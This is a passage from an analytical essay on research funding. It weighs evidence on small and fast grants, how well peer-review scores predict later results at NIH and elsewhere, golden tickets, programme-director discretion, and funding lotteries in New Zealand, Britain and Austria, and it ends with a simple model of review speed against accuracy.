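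Changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30 per cent, a realistic amount, changed the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The answers were hypothetical, and only about 3 per cent of the professors invited to the survey completed it. But because the grants were randomly assigned, the differences between them did not come from different people choosing them. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do. The average professor would give up about $50,000 for an extra year, which suggests that most care more about the amount of money than about how long it lasts.

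### Time spent raising money

Professors in the same survey spent on average 39 per cent of their working time on research and 9 per cent, or about four and a half hours a week, raising money. In contrast, more than half of Fast Grants recipients said that applications took over a quarter of their time. Both results could be right, because the recipients mostly ran laboratories that depend on grants, while the national survey included historians and linguists.

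Small grants can make the burden of applying worse. A laboratory that needs $400,000 must win four grants of $100,000 instead of one, and if each application takes the 50 working days that Austrian researchers reported, the extra paperwork could cancel out the gain from spreading the money. A short form solves most of this. If each of the 6,000 applications to Fast Grants took half an hour, applicants spent about 12 hours in total for every award, compared with 300 person-days in Austria. Late awards also waste time. HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* quotes Michael Lauer, who used to lead NIH's external grantmaking, as saying that scientists whose awards are late spend their time rewriting applications.

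### Where small grants work well

A small grant is most useful to someone who already has a salary, a place to work and most of the skills the project needs. The money can then pay for the one thing missing, such as a first experiment or a few months of an assistant's time. Small grants are also a sensible way to try out many people when the funder can't tell which of them are exceptional.

Small grants are much less suitable for building a team. A researcher with one year of money can't promise anyone a three-year job, and a newcomer may spend most of that year learning the field. Small grants also lack the security that seems to have helped HHMI scientists produce more of their best work, though this matters little to a funder who needs results within two or three years.

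A funder can avoid some of these weaknesses by making many small grants first and quickly offering larger, longer ones to the people whose early work goes well. The funder can then judge that early work as well as a short application. This approach works only if the early results are informative and the second grant arrives before the first runs out.

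## How well reviewers' scores predict later results

Careful review takes months. If reviewers' scores barely predict which projects will do well, a funder loses little by deciding quickly after a light reading. A common measure of how well they predict is selection accuracy, the correlation between reviewers' scores and the later value of the work. A correlation of 0 means the scores are no better than chance, and 1 means they predict perfectly.

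### Scores and citations at NIH

Most of the evidence comes from NIH. Three reviewers read each application closely, and the full committee then discusses and scores roughly the better half (Lindner and Nakamura 2015, *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*). NIH converts the average score into a percentile, where lower is better. An application at the 10th percentile is in the top tenth of those its committee reviewed.

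*Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015) followed 6,873 new grants from NIH's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) between 1980 and 2011. The grants led to 62,468 articles, and 22 per cent were among the 10 per cent most cited on their topic, so the institute was funding good work overall. But reviewers' percentile scores barely distinguished the grants that produced such an article from those that didn't.

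The study measured this with the "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen grant that led to a top article had a better score than a randomly chosen grant that did not. The result was 0.52, where a coin toss would give 0.5 and perfect prediction would give 1. Better-ranked grants produced slightly more top articles, but they also had larger budgets, and rank was not associated with the number of top articles per million dollars spent.

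Li and Agha (2015) found more value in reviewers' scores when they studied over 130,000 NIH project grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. A score about 10 percentile points worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer papers and 14 per cent fewer patents. They compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' earlier papers, grants and institutions. The reviewers therefore seem to have learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs.

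Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants that scored at the 20th percentile or better, the range from which NIH now makes most of its awards. Within this range, the area under the curve was 0.54, and the percentile explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17 per cent produced no citations.

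These results are compatible. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A loss of 15 per cent is about 44 citations, which is small compared with the differences between individual grants. NIH should still care about this loss because it makes thousands of grants, but a programme that makes 30 would hardly be able to detect it.

Both analyses also found that reviewers were best at recognising outstanding proposals. Li and Agha found that citations fell most steeply with worsening scores among the very best-scored grants. In the reanalysis, grants at the 2nd percentile or better received clearly more citations than the others, but among those others, percentile rank predicted little. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2018 review of 105 studies by Guthrie and colleagues, which concluded that grant review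 is at best a weak predictor of later performance.

### Why studies of funded grants hide what reviewers know

All these NIH studies are weakened by including only funded applications. If reviewers are good at spotting bad proposals, those proposals never receive money, and nobody sees how badly they would have done.

Lindner and Nakamura illustrate this with a test for choosing trainee pilots. Test scores had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training among all applicants, but only 0.18 among the best-scoring 13 per cent. The test was just as good, but the people in the smaller group had similar scores, so the scores could explain little of the variation in their success. NIH's awards are similarly concentrated among the best-scoring applications. NIH funded 17 per cent of 39,337 applications in 2007 and 2008, and 97 per cent of the winners had scores in the top 30 percentiles.

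The few low-scoring winners are also unusual. About 15 per cent of awards went to applications that NIH would have rejected if it had followed the scores strictly. Staff chose these because they judged them better than their scores suggested, and often negotiated changes to the project before funding it. A weak proposal may then do well because NIH improved it, making an accurate score look wrong.

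Lindner and Nakamura worked at the NIH centre that manages most of this reviewing, so they had a reason to defend it, but their statistical point is sound. The reanalysis by Fang and colleagues implies a correlation of about 0.09 between scores and productivity within the top fifth of applications. A rough correction for the missing applications raises this to between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on how quickly we assume quality falls further down the ranking. That would still leave most of the variation in productivity unexplained, but it is far better than chance.

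So the evidence is against making fine distinctions between good proposals, but it doesn't show that a funder can do without review. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones. A quick reading may catch most serious flaws, but none of these studies tested quick readings.

### How often different reviewers would have chosen differently

Scores can also predict badly because reviewers disagree about the same proposal. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011) estimated how often such disagreement affects who gets funded. It used 45 panels' scores for 2,705 applications to Australia's health research council in 2009. The council funded 620 of the applications (23 per cent).

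To imitate a slightly different panel, they drew at random from the scores each proposal had received, putting each score back before drawing the next. On a nine-member panel, one person's score might count twice and another's not at all. They then recalculated the averages, reranked the proposals, and repeated the process many times.

Only 9 per cent of all applications won in every draw, while 29 per cent won in only some and 61 per cent never won. Of the 620 applications that had received money, 59 per cent lost in at least one draw.

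The 59 per cent figure counts an application that lost in a single draw the same as one that lost in half of them, so it is not the share of wrong decisions. But the simulated panels consisted of people who had heard the same discussion, and Graves and colleagues expect that two separate panels would disagree more. They also cite an experiment in which new reviewers assessed 150 NSF proposals, half of which had been funded, and the decision changed for a quarter of the proposals.

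The panels were more consistent about rejections than about awards. Four fifths of the rejected applications did not win in any draw. This fits the idea that reviewers can agree on much of what to reject, even when they can't agree on how to rank the rest.

Committee meetings seem to add little to reviewers' individual scores. Wang summarises a study by Fogelholm and colleagues in which two panels assessed the same 65 proposals. The panels agreed no better after discussion than the averages of their members' earlier scores had. Wang also cites Sorrell and colleagues, who studied 1,561 outside reviews of 280 applications. The average score predicted the funding board's decision much better than a single reviewer's score did, and using more than four reviewers added little. A score that predicts a board's decision may not predict good research, but a fast funder could probably skip the meeting,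 average three or four independent scores, and lose little.

Reviewing is also a small part of the cost. Graves and colleagues put the total cost of the Australian round at A$47.9 million, of which applicants bore 85 per cent, reviewing accounted for 9 per cent and administration for 5 per cent. Applications were 70 to 120 pages long, with only nine pages for the research plan, and took a median of 22 working days to prepare. Shortening the form therefore saves much more than removing reviewers, and a funder with a two-page form can afford to have several people read each application. The estimate of applicants' time comes from just 54 applications at two institutes, but it would have to be very wrong to change this conclusion.

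### What happened when NIH funded the near misses

The best way to find out what difference a funding line makes is to fund some applications that miss it. NIH did this in 2009, when the US economic stimulus gave it $10.4 billion to spend within two years. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of NIH, planned to use some of its share for applications between the 15th and 25th percentiles that could make significant advances with a two-year grant. For early-career researchers, it planned to extend the range to the 35th percentile.

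*Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared 165 grants that the institute could fund only because of the stimulus with 458 that had met the usual funding cutoff in the same year. The median field-weighted citation impact per million dollars was 2.15 for the stimulus grants and 2.03 for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

However, the stimulus grants were smaller and shorter, with a median of $1.03 million over 3.0 years, compared with $1.87 million over 4.9 years for the others. They also led to fewer papers, about 6 per grant on average against 8.5. With diminishing returns, a smaller grant should do better per dollar if the project is equally good. If citations rise with funding to the power of 0.75, as Fortin and Currie estimated for biology, equally good projects would have scored about 16 per cent more per dollar with the stimulus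 grants than with the larger ones. The stimulus grants scored only 6 per cent more, so their projects may have been slightly weaker, but the data are too noisy to tell.

*Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014), which compared projects across the whole of NIH, was less favourable to the near misses. They had 13.8 per cent less citation impact per dollar than regular projects, and their articles were 2.2 percentage points less likely to be among the 5 per cent most cited, though they were no more likely to produce nothing. The differences almost disappeared after adjustment for features such as the size of the team, its recent grants and its institution's record. This suggests that a funder could have made much the same choice from applicants' records alone, which is hard to reconcile with Li and Agha's finding that scores were informative even after such adjustment.

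Gowder describes a third comparison, of NIH awards to small companies, in which 19 stimulus awards did about as well as 479 regular ones or slightly worse. Nineteen awards are too few to settle anything, but the pattern is similar. Near misses seem to be roughly as good as the projects just above the funding line, or a little worse. A funder needn't worry much about exactly where the line falls, but we can learn very little from the stimulus about applications far below it.

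### Golden tickets and 10,625 rejected papers

If reviewers' average scores are imprecise, a funder might do better to trust strong individual opinions. A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Villum Foundation in Denmark has given each reviewer in one programme a ticket since 2017. NSF proposes trials in its 2027 budget request, and IFP recommends that agencies test the idea. In Swiss data that Wang cites, 22 per cent of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who had scored them above the funding line, so there would be plenty of proposals to use tickets on.

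The case for golden tickets is the same as for the champion rule, that a lone supporter may have seen something the average score hides. According to Wang, *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* found no link between reviewer disagreement and higher citations. But the study covered only the 227 winners among 2,063 applications, and most proposals with one enthusiast and several doubters would have been among the losers.

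Wang's study, published in September 2026, avoids this problem by using rejected papers. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Many rejected papers later appear elsewhere and are cited. Wang studied 10,625 papers rejected from 2017 to 2024, leaving out 2020 because its scoring scale was unusual. Most had three to five reviewers.

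Wang then asked which of these papers the conference should have accepted with 10 per cent more places. Each selection rule filled the same 686 places. Wang measured the outcome by citation percentile, which ranks a paper's citations over about two years against those of that year's other submissions, with 100 as the top. The lottery drew from all the rejected papers.

| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points (95% interval) |
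|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 (4.1 to 8.7) |
| Highest single score | 5.6 (3.6 to 8.5) |
| Widest spread of scores | 1.9 (−0.3 to 4.3) |
| Lone supporter | −1.1 (−3.6 to 1.0) |

The lone-supporter rule ranked papers by the gap between their two highest scores, after adjusting that gap for the average score and the number of reviewers. A paper with scores of 8, 4 and 4 has a gap of 4 and would rank high. A paper with scores of 6, 6 and 5 has no gap, but it would rank higher under the average rule because its average is 5.7 rather than 5.3.

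Papers chosen by average score ended up 7.75 percentile points above those chosen for a lone supporter, with an interval from 4.35 to 11.09. The lone-supporter rule did about as well as drawing lots. Wang counted two rules as equivalent if they differed by less than five points. By that test, the lone-supporter rule was equivalent to drawing lots when there were 10 per cent more places, but not when there were 5 per cent more. Wang also set the five-point margin after seeing preliminary results, so the evidence for this equivalence is weaker than the evidence that choosing by average score works better than choosing for a lone supporter.

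A paper's highest single score predicted later results nearly as well as its average score, because a paper with one very high score usually has other good scores too. When Wang removed the part of the highest score that the average could explain, its predictive power disappeared. In a separate test, Wang compared 698 pairs of papers with identical average scores. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who scored it above the acceptance bar. The difference in citations was close to zero.

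Fast Grants' champion rule is closer to the highest-score rule than to the lone-supporter rule, because it also let in proposals that every reader liked. If Wang's results carry over, the programme lost little by letting one keen reader decide. But the results don't support the usual argument for champions. The better argument may be speed, since a funder can approve a proposal as soon as one reader backs it.

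These results may not carry over fully to grants. The reviewers were judging finished papers, with results they could check. A proposal gives reviewers much less to go on, so their average score may predict later results less well. The reviewers also didn't use actual golden tickets. A reviewer with only one ticket would presumably save it for something special, whereas a lone high score may come from a reviewer who gives generous scores. Wang could not identify such reviewers because the conference gives reviewers a new alias for every paper.

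Average citations are also a poor test of golden tickets, which are meant to find the rare project that changes a field. Wang found no usable citation record for 30 per cent of the rejected papers. The ranking of the rules stayed the same under three assumptions about these papers, but without any assumption the lone-supporter rule could be anywhere from about 31 points worse than a lottery to 30 points better. It seems unlikely that the missing papers include overlooked successes that would favour golden tickets, because highly cited papers are usually easy to find.

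### Programme directors who back disputed proposals

Some evidence for trusting individual judgement comes from ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy technology. It hires technical experts as programme directors for three-year terms. Outside reviewers score each proposal, but the director can overrule them. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31 per cent.

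The directors often used their freedom to depart from the reviewers' scores. Of 165 completed projects, 55 per cent would not have been funded if the agency had taken the proposals with the highest average scores. When proposals had the same average, directors tended to choose the one reviewers disagreed about more. A high top score made selection more likely, and a low bottom score did little to prevent it. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers had called "creative", even when the scores were no better.

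Goldstein and Kearney then checked whether these projects did worse than those with high scores. They found no consistent difference in publications, patent applications or signs of commercial progress, such as private investment. The two exceptions were among projects that would have lost on their lowest score, which were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and about 11 points less likely to produce any of the outcomes, though the second result is statistically weak.

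It is fair to say that the study found no clear disadvantage to funding projects with low average scores, but with 165 projects it could easily have missed a moderate one. For publications, the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point disadvantage for these projects to a 9-point advantage. The study also couldn't follow the high-scoring proposals that directors had turned down, which might have done better than either group. Most of the benefits that ARPA-E hopes for will take decades to appear. Its projects averaged $2.4 million, so they were not small grants.

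These results are consistent with Wang's, because programme directors consider more than scores. They read the proposals, the reviewers' comments and the applicants' replies, and can ask why the reviewers disagreed. They also choose projects that take different approaches to the same problem, which a reviewer who sees only a few proposals can't do. Similarly, Li and Agha found that the roughly 1 per cent of NIH grants that staff had funded despite scores worse than the 50th percentile received more citations than those scores would suggest.

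Strong support from only one reviewer may therefore be a good reason to look at a proposal again, even if it is a poor reason to fund it automatically. A fast funder could rank proposals by average score and ask someone who knows the field to spend an hour on each one with a single strong supporter. This would add little delay, since reviewing 20 such proposals would take about half a working week.

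## Experiments with funding lotteries

When reviewers can't reliably rank the applications near the funding line, a funder can choose among them by lottery. Public funders in New Zealand, Britain and Austria now do this, mostly for small grants.

### How a draw works

A funder that uses a lottery still needs reviewers. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which reviewers identify the applications that clearly deserve funding and those that clearly don't, and only the rest go into the draw. Suppose a funder can afford 20 grants and receives 100 applications. Reviewers pick out 10 as outstanding, reject 50 and can't choose between the other 40. The funder pays for the 10 and draws another 10 from the 40, so each of those 40 has a one in four chance.

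The draw saves the hours a panel would spend arguing over similar applications, but it also discards what the reviewers know about them. Choosing by average score beat a lottery in Wang's study, but that lottery drew from every rejected paper. The loss should be smaller when the lottery is limited to applications with nearly equal scores.

A lottery also creates a randomised trial, because the applicants who lose are a fair comparison group for those who win. Comparing the two groups measures the average effect of the money across everyone in the draw, whereas studies of applicants near a funding cutoff measure it only for those applicants.

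### New Zealand's winners and losers

The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using a lottery in 2013 for grants meant to support early, potentially transformative ideas. Each grant is worth NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) for up to two years. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Applicants submit six pages without their names. Three panel members each vote yes or no on whether the idea is potentially transformative and viable, and applications with at least two yes votes enter the draw. Staff use a spreadsheet to give each of these a random number, then fund them from the lowest number up until the money runs out.

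In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) used these draws as a randomised trial. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years and divided the winners' rate of output by the losers', so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The rate ratio was 0.95 for publications (95 per cent interval 0.67 to 1.39) and 1.06 for citations (0.79 to 1.43).

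Both estimates are close to 1, but they are too imprecise to show that the money had no effect. The data are compatible with anything from winners publishing a third fewer papers than losers to winners publishing 39 per cent more. The trial therefore could not rule out an effect as large as the 39 per cent gain that Azoulay and colleagues found for the far more generous Howard Hughes appointments. Philip Clarke, one of the trial's authors, called the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept in a statement published by HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford.

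One problem was that few applications lost the lottery, which left little to compare the winners with. Between 2013 and 2019 the council received 394 applications, and the panels rejected 308. Of the 86 that passed, 56 won and 30 lost. In 2016 and 2018 the council had enough money for every application that passed, so those years had no losers to compare.

The trial also counted everything the researchers published, not only the work the grant funded. A researcher who normally publishes five papers a year would publish 19 over 3.8 years. If the grant led to two more, the rate ratio would be 1.11. That would be a respectable return on NZ$150,000, but the trial was too small to distinguish it from chance. Applicants who lost the lottery could also apply again or find money elsewhere, which would further narrow the gap between the two groups.

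*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study without a lottery, compared grant winners with unsuccessful applicants weighted to resemble them. It found no significant difference in publications or citations, but the winners went on to raise considerably more research money. A grant's effect on later funding may therefore be easier to detect than its effect on publications. But later funding is a poor measure of quality, because winning one grant may itself help a researcher win the next.

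The lottery did little to reduce the work of applying, because applicants still had to persuade a panel before they could enter the draw. Of the 126 applicants who answered a survey by Liu and colleagues, 75 per cent said that knowing about the draw made no difference to the time they spent, and 16 per cent said they had spent less. The median time spent was ten days, for a six-page form.

### How many applicants a conclusive trial needs

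Stafford and colleagues work through an example of a trial to test whether a lottery leads to better research than a panel's choices. They imagine a large British health research programme that splits its applications at random into two groups, with a panel choosing the winners in one and a lottery in the other. They assume the lottery would count as a success if it raised the benefit to patients by 0.4 of a standard deviation. For a 90 per cent chance of detecting this, the trial needs 132 funded projects in each group. If one application in five succeeds, that means 660 applications per group, or 1,320 in total. A programme that could enter 180 applications a year would need 7.3 years to make the awards, and the final results would arrive around year 17.

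A trial that compares winners with losers needs fewer applications, because the losers are also part of the sample. It could detect the same difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 132 winners and 132 losers. New Zealand's draws included about 12 applications a year, so even this smaller trial would have taken more than 20 years.

But 0.4 standard deviations is a very large effect for a research grant. The NIH grants that Li and Agha studied averaged 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so an effect of that size would mean 230 extra citations, or 79 per cent more. To detect an effect of d standard deviations, each group needs about 21/d² people, so halving the effect quadruples the number needed. (The 21 comes from the 90 per cent chance of detection and the usual 5 per cent significance level.)

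| Gain in citations | Effect in standard deviations | Winners needed (and as many losers) |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 0.40 | 132 |
| 50% | 0.25 | about 330 |
| 20% | 0.10 | about 2,000 |
| 10% | 0.05 | about 8,200 |

A well-designed trial could use fewer applicants. If researchers' earlier output explained half of the variation in their later output, adjusting for it would halve the number of applicants needed. Ranking papers within their field and year would also help, because a few heavily cited papers account for much of the variation. Even so, a trial able to detect a 20 per cent gain might need 1,000 winners and 1,000 losers, and Fast Grants made only about 260 awards in total. Several funders would have to combine their lotteries, as Stafford and colleagues recommend.

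### Who applies and who wins in Britain

The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, runs a much larger lottery. Since 2022 it has drawn lots for its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000 over a maximum of two years. The Academy's Fellows check whether each application is good enough, and the roughly 60 per cent that pass go into the draw.

Applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowship programmes to check whether the lottery caused the rise. They attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the lottery. Applications increased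 from universities inside and outside the Russell Group of large research universities, and the increase was disproportionately large among Asian and British Asian researchers.

More applicants give the funder more ideas to choose from. But if the number of awards stayed the same, each applicant's chance of winning fell by almost half. The Fellows also have nearly twice as many applications to read, which must use up some of the time that the draw saves.

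The mix of winners also changed. In the first year, they came from 93 institutions, a few of which had never held one of these grants, according to the British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023). Over the first three years, the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11 to 17 per cent. Their share of applications rose just as much, from 13 to 19 per cent, so most of the change in awards came from who applied. A fair draw gives every entrant the same chance, so the remaining two-point gap between their shares of applications and awards must come from the quality check or from luck.

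Lotteries may also make rejection easier to accept. The Academy's chief executive called this an unexpected benefit, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). The New Zealand survey offers only limited support. It found that 78 per cent of winners considered the lottery acceptable, compared with 44 per cent of applicants the panel had rejected. Only five people who had lost the draw replied, and three of them approved.

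In April 2025, when the Academy extended the trial to 2028, it had no results yet on the research itself. It said three years had been too short to collect them, since the grants can last for two. The eventual analysis could be much more informative than New Zealand's, because roughly 3,000 applications should have entered the draw in the first six rounds alone. But £10,000 may have only a small effect on a scholar's output, and books in the humanities take a long time to write and to attract citations.

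The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), the part of UKRI that funds environmental science, tested whether a draw reduces bias. In 2023 it replaced two older schemes with Pushing the Frontiers, which funds the highest-rated applications and can draw lots among those in the next band. UKRI's *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’* compares about 605 applications from before the change with the same number from after it. White applicants' success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than other applicants' under the old schemes and about 9 points higher under the new one. The gaps between men and women and between applicants with and without a declared disability also shrank, but chance could explain all three changes.

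Some of the improvement came from luck in the draw. The analysts simulated the draw many times, and in a typical run the ethnicity gap was about 12 points, compared with 9 in the actual draw. The figures also depend on very few people, since applicants who were not white won only a handful of awards in either period. Even a lottery among all the fundable applications would have done little to close the gaps. Universities decide which applications to send, and reviewers decide which of those enter the draw, so a lottery can't undo any bias in those earlier choices.

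### What Austria's 1000 Ideas programme produced

Only the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) has evaluated both how its lottery selects projects and what those projects produced. The FWF asks applicants to its 1000 Ideas programme for "radically new" ideas and tells them to have the courage to fail. According to Vingre's *Funding high-risk research*, the grants run for up to two years and are worth €50,000 to €175,000, with an average of about €150,000. Recipients must already have at least a half-time research post paid for by someone else, and they can't use the grant to pay doctoral students, because a failed project could damage the students' careers.

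*Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) covers the first five calls. FWF commissioned it from Technopolis, which also evaluated the British and Viennese emergency programmes. FWF had funded 107 of 1,135 applications, or 9 per cent. Two members of its scientific board score each application without seeing the applicant's name. Applications with high average scores go to two members of an international jury. Jurors may also look at a separate group of applications whose two scores differ sharply, so a single strong supporter can get a proposal a second reading but not a grant. The jury then recommends some applications for immediate funding and puts others into a pool, from which the board draws a similar number of winners using sealed letters.

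After the award, the funded researchers' average field-weighted citation impact rose by about 0.5 relative to that of unsuccessful applicants, but the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 1.2. As in New Zealand, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the money helped. The funded researchers' papers began to draw on a wider mix of fields, but the increase was small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation, and only just larger than expected by chance.

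Vingre and colleagues describe these estimates as causal, but the estimates come from comparing everyone FWF funded with everyone it did not, including the many applicants whom reviewers had rejected. The lottery had too few winners and losers to compare them alone. The funded and unfunded groups had followed similar trends before the award, which makes the comparison more credible, but the reviewers may still have picked people who were already about to move into new fields.

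The evaluators also measured how widely citation results varied, as a sign of how risky the research was. After adjustment for average trends, the standard deviation was 3.01 for researchers with 1000 Ideas grants and 2.45 for those with FWF's ordinary project grants. The evaluators conclude that the programme's funding led to riskier results, but it seems more likely that the programme attracts people whose results vary widely anyway. The gap between unsuccessful applicants to the two programmes was almost as large (2.97 against 2.52), although it was not statistically significant. Within 1000 Ideas, results varied only slightly more among successful applicants than among unsuccessful ones.

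Vingre writes in her summary that about a quarter of awardees missed their original aims. In the survey, the figure was 21 per cent of 56 respondents, but 45 per cent still had projects under way. Among those who could say how their project had turned out, about 12 of 31, or nearly two in five, reported a failure such as a hypothesis that the data did not support. That rate is believable for risky research, though nobody asked holders of ordinary grants the same question. In answer to another question, nearly two thirds of the awardees to whom it applied said that their project had produced valuable insights even where the first approach had not worked.

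Some projects had striking successes. One team found that switching off a single gene in mice with cerebral malaria raised survival from zero to 100 per cent. Awardees have also recorded €47.5 million in follow-on funding in a monitoring system, almost three times what FWF had spent. But in the evaluators' survey, the 12 people who had already won such funding reported only about €6.2 million. The larger figure may include grants that had little to do with the original project.

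The survey of unsuccessful applicants provides a rare check on grantees' claims about what would have happened without their money. Some 56 per cent of winners said that their project would not have gone ahead, a little below the 64 per cent that Fast Grants reported, but only 37 per cent of unsuccessful applicants said that they would drop the idea. The gap suggests that winners somewhat overstate how much depended on the grant. The two figures may still be compatible, because the other unsuccessful applicants would apply again or look for money elsewhere, and some of them would presumably fail.

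### Separating the lottery from anonymity and the call for risk

In 1000 Ideas, FWF simultaneously introduced a draw, anonymous applications and an open invitation to take risks. Any of these could have influenced which projects won, so the evaluators had to separate their effects statistically. They found that past citations counted for less in the lottery and novelty counted for more. Vingre concludes that the draw makes funding depend less on applicants' citation records and favours unconventional research.

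The numbers don't support this conclusion. Among applications decided by judgement, an applicant's past citations had almost no relationship with success, so the lottery could hardly have weakened it. In the lottery, applicants with citations one standard deviation higher were 16 percentage points less likely to win, while those whose earlier papers drew on a wider mix of fields were about 10 points more likely to win. A fair draw can't favour either kind of applicant, so these patterns are most likely accidents of a small pool. The evaluators call the lottery results indicative.

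Anonymity better explains why citation records didn't matter, since reviewers can't easily reward a record they can't see. Several postdoctoral researchers told the evaluators that anonymity had helped them by letting them propose work in fields where they had no reputation. In a small country, reviewers can sometimes still identify applicants. One reviewer tried to guess who two applicants were and was right once. Anonymity also leaves reviewers knowing less about whether the applicant can do the work, and Park and colleagues found at NIH that applicants' records helped predict how projects would turn out.

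The invitation to take risks probably had the largest effect on what people proposed. Forty-eight per cent of winners and 44 per cent of losers said that their idea was entirely new and that the call had prompted it. Only 60 per cent of winners and 48 per cent of losers knew about the lottery when they applied, and most said it had not influenced their application. This suggests that a clear request for unusual ideas can elicit them, at least from people who already have a salary, whether or not the funder uses a lottery.

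A lottery could still change which projects win, by stopping a cautious jury from choosing the safest proposals. Stafford and colleagues suggest testing this cheaply with a "shadow experiment", in which a panel makes its decisions as usual and researchers calculate what a draw from the same applications would have produced. If the panel's choices were consistently less novel than a random selection, the funder would know that a lottery would help. To measure the effect of anonymity, a funder could show the applicants' names to only half of the reviewers.

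### Lotteries that take months

Most of these schemes were not fast. FWF takes about five months to decide after the deadline, and both FWF and New Zealand's council normally invite applications only once a year. The experiments therefore test ways of selecting projects and, where researchers follow the winners and losers, the effect of receiving a grant. They provide no evidence on whether faster decisions lead to better research.

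Although the draw takes minutes, the review before it takes months, so a lottery speeds up funding only if it replaces a slow step, such as a panel meeting that is hard to schedule. FWF kept its jury meeting. Its awardees liked the waiting time least of any part of the process, though 41 per cent were still very satisfied with it.

A researcher who has an idea at a random point in the year waits an average of six months for an annual deadline, then five more for FWF's decision. In its response, *1000 Ideas Evaluation*, FWF says it will consider holding two calls a year, which would cut the average total from 11 months to 8 without changing the review. It also plans to record negative results more systematically. These changes depend on its budget for 2027 to 2029.

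A fast funder with more good applications than it can fund could add a lottery with almost no delay, but it would learn from the results slowly. With 30 winners and 30 losers a year, it would need more than four years to gather enough people to detect even a 79 per cent gain in citations, and several more years for the citations to accumulate.

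## Models of the trade-off between speed, size and careful selection

A funder who can't wait years for a trial can use simple models to work out what the choice between fast and slow review depends on, as long as the numbers they produce aren't treated as measurements.

### Speed against accuracy

Careful review picks better projects but leaves less time for their results to be useful. The following formula is only illustrative, but it puts both effects into the same units:

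value of an average funded project = (m + r·s·i) × (H − d)

Here m is the average value of the applicants' projects per month of useful time, s is the standard deviation of that value, and r is selection accuracy. Selection intensity, i, is the number of standard deviations by which the winners' average score exceeds the average for all applicants. If scores follow a bell curve and the funder picks the top tenth, i is about 1.755. H is the number of months until the research stops being useful, and d is the number of months the funder takes to decide.

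Plant and animal breeders use nearly the same formula. The version in *selection intensity* (2023) multiplies i, r and the genetic spread, then divides by the length of a generation, so a quick, inaccurate test can produce faster gains than a slow, accurate one. Breeders divide by time because each generation builds on the last. A funder with a deadline instead subtracts the delay from H, because waiting uses up some of a fixed number of months.

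Suppose m and s are both 1 and the funder supports a tenth of applicants. Fast review has an accuracy of 0.2 and takes half a month, while slow review has an accuracy of 0.4 and takes nine months. The fast funder's projects are worth 1.351 a month on average and the slow funder's 1.702, or 26 per cent more. With two years left, the fast funder gets a total of 1.351 × 23.5 = 31.7 and the slow funder 1.702 × 15 = 25.5. With five years left, the slow funder gets 86.8 and the fast funder 80.4. The totals are equal when about 42 months are left.

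The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Accuracy of fast review | Accuracy of slow review | Slow review takes | Fast review wins if H is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 9 months | 42 months |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 9 months | 74 months |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 9 months | 28 months |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 9 months | 25 months |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 6 months | 27 months |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 3 months | 13 months |

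If the two methods are equally accurate, fast review is always better. The studies of NIH scores suggest an accuracy of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for full review, but nobody has measured the accuracy of a quick reading, so a funder can't tell which row applies. If the spread of projects, s, is 3 instead of 1, careful selection is worth more and the break-even in the main example falls from 42 months to 26.

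The delay is easier to measure and to change. In the main example, each month cut from the slow funder's delay shortens the break-even horizon by nearly five months. A funder who reached the same accuracy in six weeks, as distributed peer review might allow, would beat the fast funder at any horizon beyond about five months.

Accuracy also depends on how many people apply. In the model in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026), a heavier load makes reviewers' judgements noisier. If applications double and the share funded drops from 10 to 5 per cent, i rises from 1.755 to 2.063. But if the extra reading lowers accuracy from 0.2 to less than 0.17, the funder ends up with worse projects than before.

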